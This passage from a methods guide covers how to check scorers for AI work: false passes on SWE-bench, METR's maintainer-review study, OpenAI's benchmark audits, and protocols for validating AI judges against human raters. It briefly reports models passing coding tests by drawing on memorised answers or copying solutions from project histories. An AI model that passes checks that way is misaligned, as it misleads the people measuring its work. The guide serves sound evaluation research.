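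Automated tests normally give the same result each time they run on the same code in the same computing environment, so Cohen's kappa between two runs would be 1. A different operating system or version of Python can make correct code fail a test, as happened in the original SWE-bench. But a repeatable result can still be wrong. If no test includes a duplicated payslip, a function that counts a duplicated March payslip twice will pass on every run.

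Whether a verdict counts as a false pass or a false fail depends on the standard the work has to meet. A programmer might fix a bug with code that nobody else can follow. Passing that work is correct if the standard is only that the bug is gone, but it is a false pass if a maintainer would also have to accept the code.

### Code that passes but doesn't work

Some false passes don't meet even the easier standard. *SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes two causes. In a coverage gap, the tests never run part of the changed code, such as the part of the income function that handles self-employed families. In a semantic blind spot, the tests run the code but accept a wrong result, for example because they check only that the function returns a number.

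*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews an audit called PatchDiff, which covered 877 code changes that came from three AI systems and had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. When the auditors ran all of the developers' available tests, 68 of the changes (7.8%) turned out to be wrong. The auditors also generated new tests to find cases where the AI's change behaved differently from the human repair. These tests flagged 260 changes, including 215 that the developers' tests had missed.

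A change can behave differently and still be correct. The auditors inspected 77 of the flagged changes by hand and judged 22 wrong, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. The true share of false passes is therefore probably above 7.8%, but it is hard to tell by how much because two-thirds of the sample is undecided. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 251 changes from an older system, 12.75% of which were wrong but still passed.

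### What maintainers accepted

In March 2026, METR published a study that used the harder standard. METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest). They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

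The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally do, and either accepted each change or asked for revisions. They also gave a reason for each rejection and estimated how close the change was to being acceptable. METR did not tell them who or what had written a change, although it says they may have guessed from the style. To measure how consistent the maintainers were, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these.

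For its main result, METR counted a change as accepted only if it passed the tests and a maintainer would merge it. After an adjustment for the 68%, the acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the test pass rate (standard error 2.7 points). Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks on average, and that maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or about a third after the adjustment.

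| How METR calculated the gap | Test score minus maintainers' acceptance |
|---|---|
| All three projects, adjusted | 24 points |
| All three projects, unadjusted | 35 points |
| scikit-learn only, adjusted | 18 points |
| Sphinx only, adjusted | 23 points |
| pytest only, adjusted | 43 points |

The differences between projects may reflect who the maintainers were, since Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each and METR's intervals don't account for which maintainers were chosen.

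Maintainers had three main reasons for rejecting changes that had passed the tests. Some changes had poor code quality, meaning they were too long or ignored the project's conventions. Some broke other code. Others failed at the core task, because they did not fix the fault or had bugs of their own. Tests are meant to catch the last two kinds of failure, though they can hardly be expected to catch an ignored convention.

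The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core failures among its passing changes. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, acceptance barely rose, but many changes moved from failing the tests to being rejected only for quality, an improvement that can't be seen from acceptance alone.

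Maintainers may reject some work over trifles, but that can't explain most of the gap. METR recalculated it with a laxer standard, counting a change as good enough if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human-written changes met that standard, and the unadjusted gap was still 24 points.

METR also looked for false fails, where the tests reject valid work. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found false fails on only one task. The 95% interval for 1 in 27 runs from almost zero to 19%, and METR hadn't chosen the 31 changes at random, so this is weak evidence that false fails are rare. The main result would still hold with quite a few of them, though. If maintainers would have accepted a tenth of the changes that failed, their overall acceptance rate would rise by about 4 points and the unadjusted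 gap would shrink from 35 points to 31.

### Dividing by the human baseline

METR's adjustment divides the share of AI changes that maintainers accept by the share of human changes that they accept. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, then

adjusted acceptance = 0.34 ÷ 0.68 = 0.50.

The test score needs no such correction, because all the human changes pass the tests.

Dividing the AI's 34% acceptance rate by the 68% rate for human changes gives the true share of acceptable AI work if all 47 human changes deserved acceptance, maintainers wrongly reject good AI work as often as good human work, and they never accept bad work by mistake. Each assumption is doubtful. A project's standards can rise over the years, so some of the human changes may fall short today, which would make the adjusted AI score too high. A maintainer may also have recognized code that was already in the project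 and accepted it for that reason, which would make the 68% too high and the adjusted AI score too low. And if maintainers mistakenly accept one bad change in ten, the share of acceptable AI work is 41% rather than 50%, because (0.34 − 0.10) ÷ (0.68 − 0.10) = 0.41.

The baseline is also imprecise. With 47 changes, the 95% interval around 68% runs from about 54% to 80%, so the adjusted score of 50% could be from 43% to 63%, even without counting uncertainty about the AI's own results. METR acknowledges that it left this uncertainty out.

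METR was right to publish both figures. The adjusted figure is better for comparing AI work with human work that a project has already merged, while the unadjusted figure is better for finding out how often a maintainer would accept an AI's change as it stands.

Even in the adjusted comparison, the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do, and thinks better instructions might solve many of the quality problems. The maintainers lacked the automated checks that normally run alongside a review, but METR told them the changes had passed tests, which may have made them more lenient. It also asked them to ignore whether a change included new tests, a requirement that AI changes often failed to meet in an earlier pilot.

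### The pilot, and newer models

That pilot, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, used 18 tasks from the productivity trial in which Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed developers down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of the model's changes and found none that a project could merge without further work.

None of the 15 changes met the standard, but 11 had also failed the tests, so only the other four are informative about false passes. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a fault in its core function. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing change, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original programmers took on average to do the tasks. Repair time is a useful measure for a human-AI evaluation because someone who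 gets a nearly finished change from an AI may still save time. But the estimates were rough, and they came from people who did not maintain the projects.

The March study was a large improvement, with real maintainers, five models and a human baseline. Its newest model dates from late 2025, and there appears to be no direct replication with newer ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes abilities that are also getting harder to measure, so the 24-point figure may not hold for current systems. METR's data don't establish which way that figure is changing. Acceptance seemed to rise more slowly than test scores, but that result disappeared when METR kept only the models that were the best of their time.

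The closest thing to newer evidence is *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), from Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent. It describes a benchmark of 150 tasks from 36 projects, whose maintainers wrote down what a change must do before they would merge it. Tests check some of these criteria and a language model checks others. A change that fails any essential criterion scores zero. At the benchmark's release in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the hardest 50 tasks.

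A test can miss problems that a maintainer cares about. For example, one task required a new function that every warning message in a program should go through. For warnings of several lines, Opus 4.8 kept sending the first line through the new function and the rest directly to the place where warnings currently appear. The user would see the same text, so a test of the output couldn't detect the difference. But if somebody later changed where warnings go, the message would be split in two. This solution failed the maintainers' criteria.

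These scores don't replicate METR's result. No maintainer read the models' changes and decided whether to merge them, and Cognition chose hard tasks, so its scores can't be compared with METR's 24 points. Lu and colleagues advertise an "81% lower false positive rate" than SWE-bench Pro, a rival benchmark, but elsewhere apply the 81% to both false positives and false negatives. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's leaderboard has already moved to version 2.0.

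### How OpenAI audited two coding benchmarks

METR's maintainers saw few false fails. OpenAI searched for them where they were most likely, among tasks that a strong model kept failing.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and keeping 500. According to *Autonomous Code Review* (2026), the reviewers' quality concerns ruled out 68.3% of the sample. In February 2026, OpenAI audited the 138 remaining tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each task, and a further team checked every problem they raised. The audit still found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

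In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow because they required details the task never mentioned. One task asked for a diagram tool to read type hints (notes in the code about what kind of data a function expects). The tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, the name the original programmer had chosen, so correct solutions that used another name failed.

Another 26 had tests that checked for things outside the task. One description mentioned only that a mathematical function missed a solution, but the tests also covered two other faults that the original programmer had repaired at the same time. The remaining seven tasks had other problems.

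The 82 tasks are 16% of the benchmark, and the real share of flawed tasks could be higher because nobody audited the other 362. Epoch AI had earlier estimated it at 5% to 10%. The audit is much less informative about false passes because it started from failures.

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers, which made the problem of narrow tests worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's researchers considered almost impossible, and in one, its written reasoning drew on knowledge of a later version of the software. A test that requires a name the task doesn't state will fail a programmer who solves the problem from scratch, but may pass a model that learned the name in training. In a human-AI trial, the same test would favour the arm with AI and inflate the measured uplift, even if both arms produced equally good code.

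OpenAI stopped publishing its scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI developed. Within five months, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the audit | February 2026 | July 2026 |
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks examined closely | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that an automatic filter flagged |
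| Engineers per task | At least six | Five |
| Tasks judged faulty | 82 (16% of the set) | 249 (34%) by the engineers; 200 (27%) by AI agents and a researcher |
| OpenAI's response | Stopped reporting scores; recommended SWE-bench Pro | Withdrew the recommendation; named no replacement |

In the second audit, AI agents that could run the code examined each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. The engineers formed their own view before they saw the automatic analysis. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Scores on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones.

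Some of those passes may be false. The engineers named weak tests, which let incomplete work through, as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents and the researcher named them in 4.1%. Models may also have passed by copying solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied from the projects' histories.

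Both audits began with tasks that looked suspicious, so they can't give error rates for the tests as a whole. Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark, drew 30 tasks from SWE-bench Pro at random and had a language model judge whether each of several hundred attempts really solved its task. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that the tests accepted wrong work 8.5% of the time and rejected correct work 24% of the time. Random sampling makes these figures more useful than a list of faulty tasks, but they depend on an AI judge and only 30 tasks. None of the three audits involved asking the software's maintainers whether they would accept the work.

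### How to check any rule-based scorer

A team can start looking for errors in its scorer before it collects any data. Under Cognition's procedure, the person who writes a task tries to get a bad solution past the scorer, then writes a good solution that differs from the expected one to see whether it fails. Suppose the appeal-letter team writes a program that passes any letter containing both "March" and "twice". The program would pass "We phoned you twice in March and nobody answered", which gives no ground for appeal, and fail "Our March pay appears two times in your figures", which gives a valid one.

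This exercise reveals kinds of error but not how common they are. To estimate that, the team needs a random sample of the letters that the program passed and a separate random sample of those it failed. People who would use the work should review both. Here that means housing officers, or benefits advisers if no officer will take part. Suppose the improved program passes 600 of the trial's 770 letters, and the reviewers read 60 from each group:

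| | Program passed | Program failed |
|---|---|---|
| Letters in the trial | 600 | 170 |
| Letters reviewed | 60 | 60 |
| Program's verdict wrong | 12 (20%) | 6 (10%) |
| Estimated wrong verdicts among all letters | 120 | 17 |

If the team had instead drawn 120 letters from the whole pile, only about 26 would have been fails, too few to learn much about false fails. A team that reviews only passes, or only fails, learns nothing about the other kind of error.

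The percentages in the table show how far a pass or a fail can be trusted. To find out how often the program passes a bad letter, the team has to divide by the number of bad letters. About 120 of the passes and 153 of the fails are bad letters, so the program passes about 120 of 273 bad letters, or 44%. It fails 17 of 497 good letters, or about 3%. If a report gives a "false-pass rate" without its denominator, readers can't tell whether it is the share of passes that are bad (20% here) or the share of bad letters that pass (44%). Datacurve's 8.5% is hard to interpret for this reason.

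Sixty letters per group give only rough estimates. The 95% interval is about 12% to 32% for the 20% rate and about 5% to 20% for the 10% rate. If the team wants to correct the measured uplift for these errors, it needs separate samples from each arm, because an assistant that often writes "counted twice" could change both rates.

Reviewers should not know the program's verdict, because it could sway them. They will also make mistakes, so the team can follow METR's example and mix in letters from past appeals that the housing office upheld. If reviewers reject a third of those letters, some of the program's apparent false passes may be good letters that reviewers wrongly rejected.

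## How is an AI judge validated against human raters?

A program that searches a letter for "March" and "twice" cannot assess the letter's argument. An AI judge can score each letter against the rubric at far lower cost than a benefits adviser, but nobody knows how often it is right until people have scored some of the same letters.

An AI judge's accuracy depends heavily on the task. JUDGE-BENCH, an earlier survey by Bavaresco and colleagues, compared 11 AI judges with people on 20 language tasks. It found large differences between tasks as well as between models, and recommended checking a judge against people for each new use. The differences between tasks persist with newer models. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on three benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, where people had compared pairs of chatbot replies, and twentieth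 on JudgeBench, where the labels record which reply is objectively correct. A judge's published results are therefore weak evidence of how well it will score appeal letters.

### A protocol for the appeal letters

The team could validate a judge for the trial's 770 letters like this:

1. Set aside 60 letters, 30 from each arm, for tuning. Three advisers score them, and the team uses them to write and revise the judge's prompt.
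2. Freeze the judge. The team records the exact model version, the prompt, the settings, the number of runs per letter and the rule for combining the runs.
3. Draw a validation set at random from the remaining letters, 100 from each arm.
4. Have three advisers score all 200 letters separately, with the same rubric as the judge. They don't see each other's scores, the judge's verdict or the arm.
5. Run the frozen judge on the same 200 letters.
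6. Calculate how often the advisers agree with each other and how often the judge agrees with each adviser.

If the judge does badly, the team can revise it, but it then needs new letters for the next check, because the best of many prompts tried on the same letters may score well partly by luck. Suppose the team tries 20 prompts, each of which would be right about 85% of the time in the long run. If their mistakes were unrelated, the best of the 20 would score about 94% on 60 letters. Prompts for the same model tend to make similar mistakes, so the real inflation would be smaller, but the team would need new letters to estimate it.

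As with a rule-based program, the validation has to cover both arms. In *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent*, Slonim, Slobodkin and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to compare four versions of a system that answers questions about places, such as how long people in Sierra Leone must travel for emergency obstetric care. They rightly tuned the judge's prompt on a separate set of questions, but all 69 answers in the validation came from the two strongest versions, 57 from one and 12 from the other. They did not check the judge on the two weaker versions, which scored between 0 and 3.3 out of 100. The stronger versions scored about 48 or more, so a judge that scored the weaker versions too low is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the omission could matter if the scores were closer.

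Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes change hosted models without announcing it, which makes a hosted judge hard to freeze. The team should therefore score all the letters within a few days and check the judge for drift, as it does the advisers, by rescoring some letters. If the judge's verdicts have shifted, the validation may no longer apply.

At $20 a rating, having three advisers score the 60 tuning letters and 200 validation letters would cost $15,600, while having two advisers score all 770 letters would cost $30,800. Using the judge therefore saves about half the money here, and would save much more in a trial with thousands of letters. In a trial with 200 letters, the advisers might as well score them all.

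### Counting each kind of error

A confusion matrix counts how often the judge's verdicts match the reference labels and how often each kind of error occurs. Here the reference label is the verdict of at least two of the three advisers, and the figures are invented:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers pass, judge passes | 37 | 47 |
| Advisers pass, judge fails (false fail) | 3 | 3 |
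| Advisers fail, judge passes (false pass) | 3 | 9 |
| Advisers fail, judge fails | 57 | 41 |
| Agreement | 94% | 88% |
| Share of bad letters that the judge passes | 5% | 18% |

The judge agrees with the advisers on 91% of letters overall, but it passes 18% of the bad letters written with AI and only 5% of those written without it. The uplift is 10 percentage points by the advisers' labels and 16 by the judge's verdicts. The 95% intervals are about 10% to 31% for the 18% false-pass rate and about 2% to 14% for the 5% rate, so 100 letters per arm are barely enough to tell the two rates apart.

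*MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) breaks down an AI judge's errors more fully than most studies do. It is a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional tasks that depend on reading drawings, charts or medical images. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, opens the finished files and decides whether they meet each criterion in a rubric. To validate the judge, Singh and colleagues had three experts separately grade one piece of AI work from each of 50 tasks, without knowing which model had produced it.

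For every 1,000 criteria, the majority of experts passed 658 and failed 342. The judge failed 14 of the 658 and passed 24 of the 342. False passes often occurred when the work contained the right value somewhere but gave a different one as its answer. Many false fails occurred because the judge matched text too strictly or read the code of an interactive page without running it. A team can rewrite the judge's prompt to address each fault, then check the result on new work.

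Even a low error rate per criterion can produce many errors in a combined score. The judge marked as unmet about 2.1% of the criteria that the experts marked as met. The average MKA task has 71 criteria, so if these errors were independent, a flawless piece of work would get full marks only about 22% of the time (0.979⁷¹). Singh and colleagues report a weighted share of criteria met instead of an all-or-nothing score, partly because a single judge error could change the latter. A trial that will report whether each letter meets every criterion has to validate that overall verdict as well as the judgments on individual criteria.

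For their intervals, Singh and colleagues resampled whole tasks, because criteria for the same piece of work are likely to go wrong together.

### Two benchmarks with very different human agreement

The two Google studies reached almost opposite results:

| | MKA | Geospatial study |
|---|---|---|
| What the scorer decides | Pass or fail on each detailed criterion | Good, partial or poor for the whole analysis |
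| Work scored | 50 pieces of work, many criteria each | 69 answers |
| Agreement among three experts | 99.8% | Krippendorff's alpha 0.56 |
| Agreement with the judge | 96.2% between the judge and the experts | Alpha 0.57 with the judge as a fourth rater |

The MKA judge is probably more accurate than the geospatial judge, although it looks worse when each is compared with human experts. The MKA rubric gives the expected value for each item and how far an answer may differ from it, so the experts had little to disagree about. The judge differs from an expert on 3.8% of criteria, nearly 20 times as often as a second expert would. Singh and colleagues correctly report the judge's agreement with experts as 96.4% of human agreement, but that figure hides the difference in disagreement rates. Their 96.2% agreement rate between judge and expert may also not hold for the whole rubric, because they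 checked only the more heavily weighted criteria and removed some easy passes.

Slonim and colleagues' experts had the much harder task of deciding whether an analysis was as useful as one that followed a reference plan, even if it used different data. Their alpha of 0.56 is below the 0.667 that Krippendorff requires for even tentative conclusions. The AI judge agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. Its alpha with each expert was 0.55, 0.57 and 0.64, compared with 0.53, 0.56 and 0.59 for the three pairs of experts. On a scale from 0 to 1, its scores differed from the experts' average by 0.20 per answer, but it was only 0.01 more lenient overall.

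Those pairwise figures are more informative than the 0.57. When a judge joins three experts, three of the six pairs contain only experts, which dilutes the effect of a bad judge on the overall figure. If the judge's alpha with each expert had been 0.40, the alpha for all four raters would have fallen only to about 0.48.

The interval for the agreement of 0.56 is 0.42 to 0.67, and the interval for 0.57 is 0.45 to 0.67. Overlapping intervals don't prove that the judge is as good as an expert. A better check is to calculate both kinds of agreement in every bootstrap sample and put an interval on the difference, which shows how much worse the judge could plausibly be.

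### What "as good as a human rater" means when raters disagree

Suppose each adviser is right about 70% of difficult letters and their mistakes are unrelated. Two advisers then agree on 58% of the letters (0.7² + 0.3²). A judge with the same accuracy, and unrelated mistakes of its own, also agrees with each adviser on 58%, even though it is wrong about 30% of the letters. A perfect judge would agree with each adviser on only 70%, so low agreement with people doesn't by itself show that a judge is bad.

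Matching human agreement therefore shows only that the team could replace one rater with the judge without making the panel noticeably less consistent. It does not show that the judge could replace the whole panel, or that its scores are accurate, since the judge and the advisers may share a bias. In the geospatial study, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of three experts a reliability of about 0.79, if alpha is taken as the reliability of one expert. That average would correlate at about 0.89 (the square root of 0.79) with the judgment the experts share, and a single expert's scores at about 0.75. The judge's scores correlated at 0.72 with the experts' average, or about 0.81 after allowing for noise in that average (0.72 ÷ 0.89). By this rough calculation, the judge does slightly better than one expert and worse than the average of three. The judge also benefited from averaging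 three runs, which Slonim and colleagues did in the benchmark too.

If a team's advisers often disagree with each other, the team should address that before it evaluates the judge, for instance by clarifying the rubric. It can also include some letters whose quality it knows from other evidence, such as old appeals with a payslip error that anyone can confirm by recalculating, and compare both the judge's and the advisers' ratings with the right answer.

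### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) provides a yes-or-no test of whether an AI judge performs "about as well as people", a standard too vague to be a pass mark on its own. The test needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

With three advisers, Asma, Ben and Carol, the test first leaves Asma out and compares both her verdict and the judge's with Ben's and Carol's on each letter. Suppose that, of 100 letters, Asma matches Ben and Carol better on 10, the judge matches them better on 6, and Asma and the judge tie on 84. The judge then does at least as well as Asma on 90 letters, a share of 0.90, and Asma does at least as well as the judge on 94, or 0.94.

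The judge doesn't have to beat Asma. It has to be better than Asma's share minus a margin, ε, which allows for the higher cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd-workers. The test statistic is

t = (0.94 − 0.90 − ε) ÷ 0.04,

where 0.04 in the denominator is the standard error of the difference in this example. With ε = 0.2, t is −4.0, and the judge beats Asma easily. With ε = 0.1, t is −1.5, which is not significant. The test then leaves out Ben and Carol in turn and corrects for having made three comparisons. A judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters, which here means two of the three.

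The choice of margin can decide the result, so the team should fix and justify it in the registered plan. With a margin of 0.2, a judge can qualify even if it is clearly worse than an adviser. That is hard to defend in a trial designed to detect a gain of ten percentage points, even though random mistakes do less harm than mistakes concentrated in one arm.

A set with few good letters makes the test much too easy. If all three advisers fail the same 90 letters and pass the other 10, a judge that fails every letter does at least as well as any adviser on 90 of them. With ε = 0.2, t is about −3.3 for each adviser, so the judge passes the test even though it does not distinguish good letters from bad. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified test for unbalanced labels. A confusion matrix would also show that the judge failed all 10 good letters.

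They ran the standard test on ten datasets with six models from 2024. At least one model passed on nine of the ten, given the right prompt, but results also varied within tasks. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about color, but the models did poorly on questions about shape. A judge could likewise pass for "states the reference number" and fail for "gives a valid ground", so each criterion needs its own check.

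A model can pass the test on a task where it often disagrees with the human raters. In Calderon and colleagues' results, GPT-4o passed on a task about how pairs of words are related, though it matched the majority label only 38% of the time. It failed on MT-Bench, where it matched the majority 68% of the time. The word task had 16 categories, which makes a match harder, and the crowd-workers who did it agreed with each other only 33% of the time. GPT-4o was good enough to replace one of them, but few researchers would want to base a conclusion on labels from either. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately choose weak raters to make a model look good. They ask researchers to report how well the raters agree and, if agreement is low, to use a margin below 0.1 and more items.

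The test also assumes that the other raters are the best guide to the truth. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the labels are categories, the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority verdict. A judge that identified a valid ground that all three advisers had missed would therefore lose points.

The original version suits studies in which the same people score every item, which is rare in large trials, where each adviser may read a different share of the letters. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement by repeatedly resampling the items, drawing several human scores for each, and replacing one of them with the judge's score. The judge qualifies if agreement in the panels that include it is not meaningfully lower than in the all-human panels. About 100 items were often enough, and models qualified in about half of the real-world cases tested.

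### The z-score test in Judge's Verdict

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, ask whether a judge could pass for one of the human raters. They collected 1,994 answers to questions, and three people scored each one against a reference answer as right, partly right or wrong. The 54 models they tested first had to reach a correlation of 0.80 with the average human score. Because a judge can correlate well with people and still be too harsh, those that succeeded faced a second test based on Cohen's kappa:

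z = (judge's average kappa with the three people − average kappa between people) ÷ standard deviation of the kappas between people.

Han and colleagues call a judge "human-like" if its z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if its z is above 1, which means it agrees with people more than they agree with each other. Of the 54 models, 36 passed the correlation test. Of those 36, 27 also passed the z test, 23 as human-like and 4 as super-consistent.

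The weak point is the standard deviation. Three raters form only three pairs, so it is calculated from only three kappas, however many answers they scored. Suppose those kappas are 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82. Their standard deviation is 0.016, and a judge with an average kappa of 0.77 gets a z of −1.8 and fails. If the kappas are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, the average is the same but the standard deviation is 0.082. The same judge now gets a z of −0.4 and passes, only because agreement varies more from one pair of human raters to another.

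The published scores are also slightly puzzling. Han and colleagues give GPT-4.1 a positive z of 0.41, although its kappa of 0.792 is below the average human kappa of 0.801. The calculation must have used a lower human average for that model. This could affect models near the boundary, but it would hardly change the broad ranking.

A judge can be super-consistent because it is more accurate than the advisers or because it has learned a bias they all share. In the example of advisers who are right 70% of the time, a perfect judge would agree with them more often than they agree with each other. Han and colleagues accept that the pattern could mean better reliability or an oversimplified view of difficult answers.

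The two tests can give opposite results for the same judge. The MKA judge matched experts about 3.6 percentage points less often than they matched each other, so it would pass the alternative annotator test even with a margin of 0.1. But the experts' three kappas averaged 0.996, so they can't differ by much, and the judge's kappa of 0.91 would give a z of about −15 or lower, which fails the second test. The first test allows a fixed loss of agreement, while the second allows only as much variation as the people show. Neither allowance is based on the decision that the trial has to inform. As with a pair of advisers, the charity would learn more by comparing the uplift calculated from each scorer's verdicts on the same 200 letters.

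### Scoring before seeing the judge's verdict

As a shortcut, some teams show people the AI judge's score and ask whether they accept it. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) used both methods in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, so their results show how much the two methods can differ. In their benchmark, AI models answer questions from business school cases, and an AI judge scores each answer against a checklist.

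Three people experienced in grading business cases examined ten of these answers. Each wrote a checklist and scored the answer with it before seeing the automated checklist and score.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated scores that graders called acceptable or mainly acceptable | 96% |
| Automated scores within ten points of a grader's own score | 40% |
| Pairs of graders whose scores were within ten points of each other | 46.7% |
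| Spearman correlation between automated and human scores | 0.54 |

The independent scores suggest that the judge differs from the graders about as much as they differ from each other, and that it is more lenient by 6.4 points on average. Reporting the first figure without these scores would make the judge look nearly perfect.

The graders may have had reasons other than carelessness for accepting scores so different from their own. They may have thought that several scores were reasonable for the same open-ended answer, shifted their judgment towards the number on the screen, or found it easier to accept a score than to argue with it. The endorsement rate doesn't show which of these reasons applied. In the one case where a grader rejected the automated score, the three human scores ranged from 0% to 100%.

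The independent comparison also has limits. The graders wrote their own checklists, averaging about 11 items, so their scores differ partly because they were looking for different things. They would probably have agreed more with a shared checklist. Ten answers also give only 30 pairs of graders, so 46.7% means 14 pairs. The difference between 40% and 46.7% is far too small to show that the judge is worse than a person. Patel and colleagues claim only that automated scores point in the same direction as human ones and are suitable for tracking progress, which is about as much as ten answers can support.

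Three AI judges from different companies also scored answers from three models to all 615 questions. The judges ranked the models in the same order overall, but agreed on the order for only 35% of individual questions. The overall ranking therefore didn't depend on which of the three judges was used. It could still reflect a preference that all three share, so agreement among AI judges can't replace comparison with human raters.

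The same caution applies to the FeedbackWriter trial, in which teaching assistants who saw an AI's judgments kept 88% of them. That figure describes how people work with AI suggestions, which may be what a university wants to know if teaching assistants will always have the final say. It doesn't measure independent agreement, which a team could estimate by hiding the AI's judgments for a random tenth of the essays.

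### Exact match

Exact match, or percent agreement with the human label, is the measure most often reported for an AI judge. Norman and colleagues compared it with Cohen's kappa for 21 judges. On MT-Bench, exact match ranged from 79% to 85%, while kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. The gap between the two measures was at least 34 points for every judge. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and about 10 on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two replies.

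Norman and colleagues say that a judge with 85% exact match on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. Chance can't explain the whole gap. People could choose the first reply, the second or a tie, and Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about one-third. With 85% agreement, kappa would then be (0.85 − 0.33) ÷ 0.67, or about 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 would mean the judge agreed with people on only about 65% of the items.

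The likely explanation is that exact match, as they define it, leaves out every item that people called a tie, and a judge that rarely calls ties will do worst on those items. If kappa includes them, the two figures cover different sets of items. Norman and colleagues are right that exact match makes the judges look better than they are, but it does so partly by leaving out the hard cases. A report on the appeal letters should therefore give a chance-corrected figure and say how many letters it left out and why, for instance because the advisers couldn't agree.

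### Running the judge more than once

How often a judge repeats its verdict on a second run depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. In earlier research that Norman and colleagues cite, judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at a temperature of 0, but sometimes only 70% at a temperature of 1.

Measuring the judge's consistency takes at least three runs on each letter in the validation set. Norman and colleagues advise turning off caching, which returns a stored reply when a request is repeated. Otherwise, the judge would look perfectly consistent because it had scored each letter only once.

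Judges are also less consistent on harder work. Among the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues ran repeatedly, average reliability between runs was 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on the harder JudgeBench. A check on easy letters would therefore overstate the judge's consistency on borderline ones.

Taking the majority verdict of several runs removes some random errors, but it doesn't help if the judge misreads a letter the same way every time. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, had the highest reliability between runs of all the judges, at 0.99, but its kappa on JudgeBench was the third lowest, at 0.29, and its verdicts depended heavily on which reply came first.

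Validation should use the same number of AI judge runs per letter as the trial. If the team validates the average of three runs but scores each trial letter only once, the published agreement with human raters will be too high.

### Scales, examples and prompts

The question a judge answers can matter as much as the choice of model. Experts agreed almost perfectly when they checked MKA's specific criteria, but only moderately when they rated a whole geospatial analysis. The two studies involved different work, so the difference in agreement can't be attributed entirely to the scale. Still, "Does the letter say that the office counted the March pay twice?" is easier to answer consistently than "How good is this appeal, from 1 to 5?"

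When RAND compared five grading methods, a single plain rubric did best. A team that wants a more elaborate method, such as a panel of judges or a long series of prompts, should first show on its tuning letters that the plain rubric does worse.

Judges may also use a numerical scale differently from people even when they can tell good work from bad. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, no model passed when given only instructions for rating summaries from 1 to 5. With four scored examples added to the prompt, two models usually passed. The researchers think the examples brought the models' use of the scale closer to the human raters'. Examples helped nearly all the judges they tested, whereas asking for step-by-step reasoning before the score made results worse in 45% of cases. Calderon and colleagues tested models from 2024, and Norman and colleagues turned off the built-in reasoning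 of newer ones, so neither study shows how well a current judge does when it reasons at length.

For the appeal letters, four examples might include a good and a bad letter from each arm. They should come from the tuning set, because a validation letter can't be used to test the judge once the judge has been shown its score.

The judge and the advisers also need matching scales. In Han and colleagues' study, people could give 0, 0.5 or 1. The judge scored each answer twice, with the order of the answer and the reference swapped, and its final score was the average. When the two scores were one step apart, the average was 0.25 or 0.75, which no person could have given. A team that averages scores this way should decide how to round them before calculating kappa, since rounding them all up would make the judge more lenient.

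## How do scoring errors distort the measured effect of AI help, and can they be corrected?

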